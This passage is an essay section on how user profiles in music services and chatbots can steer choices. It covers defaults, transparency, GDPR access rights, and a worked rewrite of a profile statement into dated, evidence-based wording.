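A polished description can make it harder to imagine alternatives. In the first study by Kim and colleagues, one participant said that shadows and rounded edges made an interface look finished, so changing it was not his first instinct. Another said that after seeing one version, "nothing better comes to mind". Both were judging software layouts, but a confident paragraph about someone's taste might have a similar effect.

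A music service could offer folk and rock playlists alongside the jazz one. A chatbot that recommends a quiet restaurant in Singapore could also say when the open-air food centres are least crowded. Showing alternatives helps even people who never read their profile, because they can only choose from the options they see. If jazz starts playing automatically, telling the listener that it was chosen based on their profile may not be enough, since disclosing the defaults that Steffel and colleagues studied did not weaken their effect. Letting the listener choose between the three playlists would remove the default.

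Limiting these changes makes personalisation less convenient. A tired listener may just want the music to start, and Spotify's profiles helped software predict what people would play. A service could keep the automatic playlist for everyday listening and offer a wider choice when someone is exploring, which is probably when their tastes are easiest to change.

### Leaving the label out of replies

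Suppose the office worker asks whether to take the travelling job, and the chatbot begins, "As someone who values your career..." The chatbot is now describing the worker without being asked, just before an important decision, and it may repeat the description in its next answer. Some people might choose what fits the description, and others might choose the opposite. The chatbot could instead say that the job pays more but means six nights a month away from home, and ask whether the pay or the time at home matters more to the worker.

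No experiment seems to have tested this phrase, but the user loses no useful information about the job if it is removed. The guidance that Mowshowitz summarises also supports removing it, since OpenAI wants its model to work personal context into answers silently or naturally where possible. However, if the chatbot still uses the profile, the user can no longer see that the profile has shaped the advice.

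### The conflict with transparency

Software can still use a profile that is hidden from the people it describes. Its recommendations can change what they play, and they can't correct the profile because they can't see it. Under the third position, hiding the profile could be worse than showing it, because the influence is hidden too.

Hiding the description from the user may also be illegal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right of access to the personal data that companies hold about them, and a written description of an identifiable user's preferences will often count as personal data. But this right doesn't require a company to put the description on the home screen or repeat it in conversation. Showing it on request can provide access while limiting its influence, though people who ask may still be influenced by what they read.

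A gentler description could create a new problem if it hides the one the service actually uses. A listener might see "You played 14 jazz albums in March" while the recommendation software still uses "jazz lover". The visible text is harmless in itself, but it misleads the listener about how the service treats them. The company should either use the gentler description everywhere or let people see the other one too.

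A chatbot could put a small link marked "Personal information used" below any answer affected by a user's profile. Users who opened the link would see which statement about them the system had used and could ask for an answer without it. They would then see that statement only after the advice, and only if they wanted to. Users who don't want the profile to influence answers at all should be able to turn off its use, not just its display.

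### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose the office worker had 20 chats in March, of which 14 were about work and two about family. A system could turn "You value career over family" into a safer description in stages:

| Change | New wording |
|---|---|
| Remove the claim about values | "You talk about work more than family." |
| Say where the evidence comes from | "You talk to this chatbot about work more than family." |
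| Add dates and amounts | "In March, 14 of your 20 chats here were about work and two were about family." |
| Add a counterexample | "In one of them, you moved a client meeting so you could go to a school play." |
| Ask instead of concluding | "Should any of this affect the answers you get?" |
| Add an expiry date | "This note will be deleted on 30 June." |

The first change matters most, because counting topics can't show what someone would give up to get something else. The second reminds the reader that they may talk about their family elsewhere. The last three add sentences to the third version instead of replacing it. The counterexample needs care, because one school play doesn't prove that the person puts family first either.

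The result is much longer than the original, and the chatbot may not need any of it. If it only has to schedule meetings, it can ask when the person is free and store the answer: "No meetings after 5 p.m. on Wednesdays, as you asked on 12 March."
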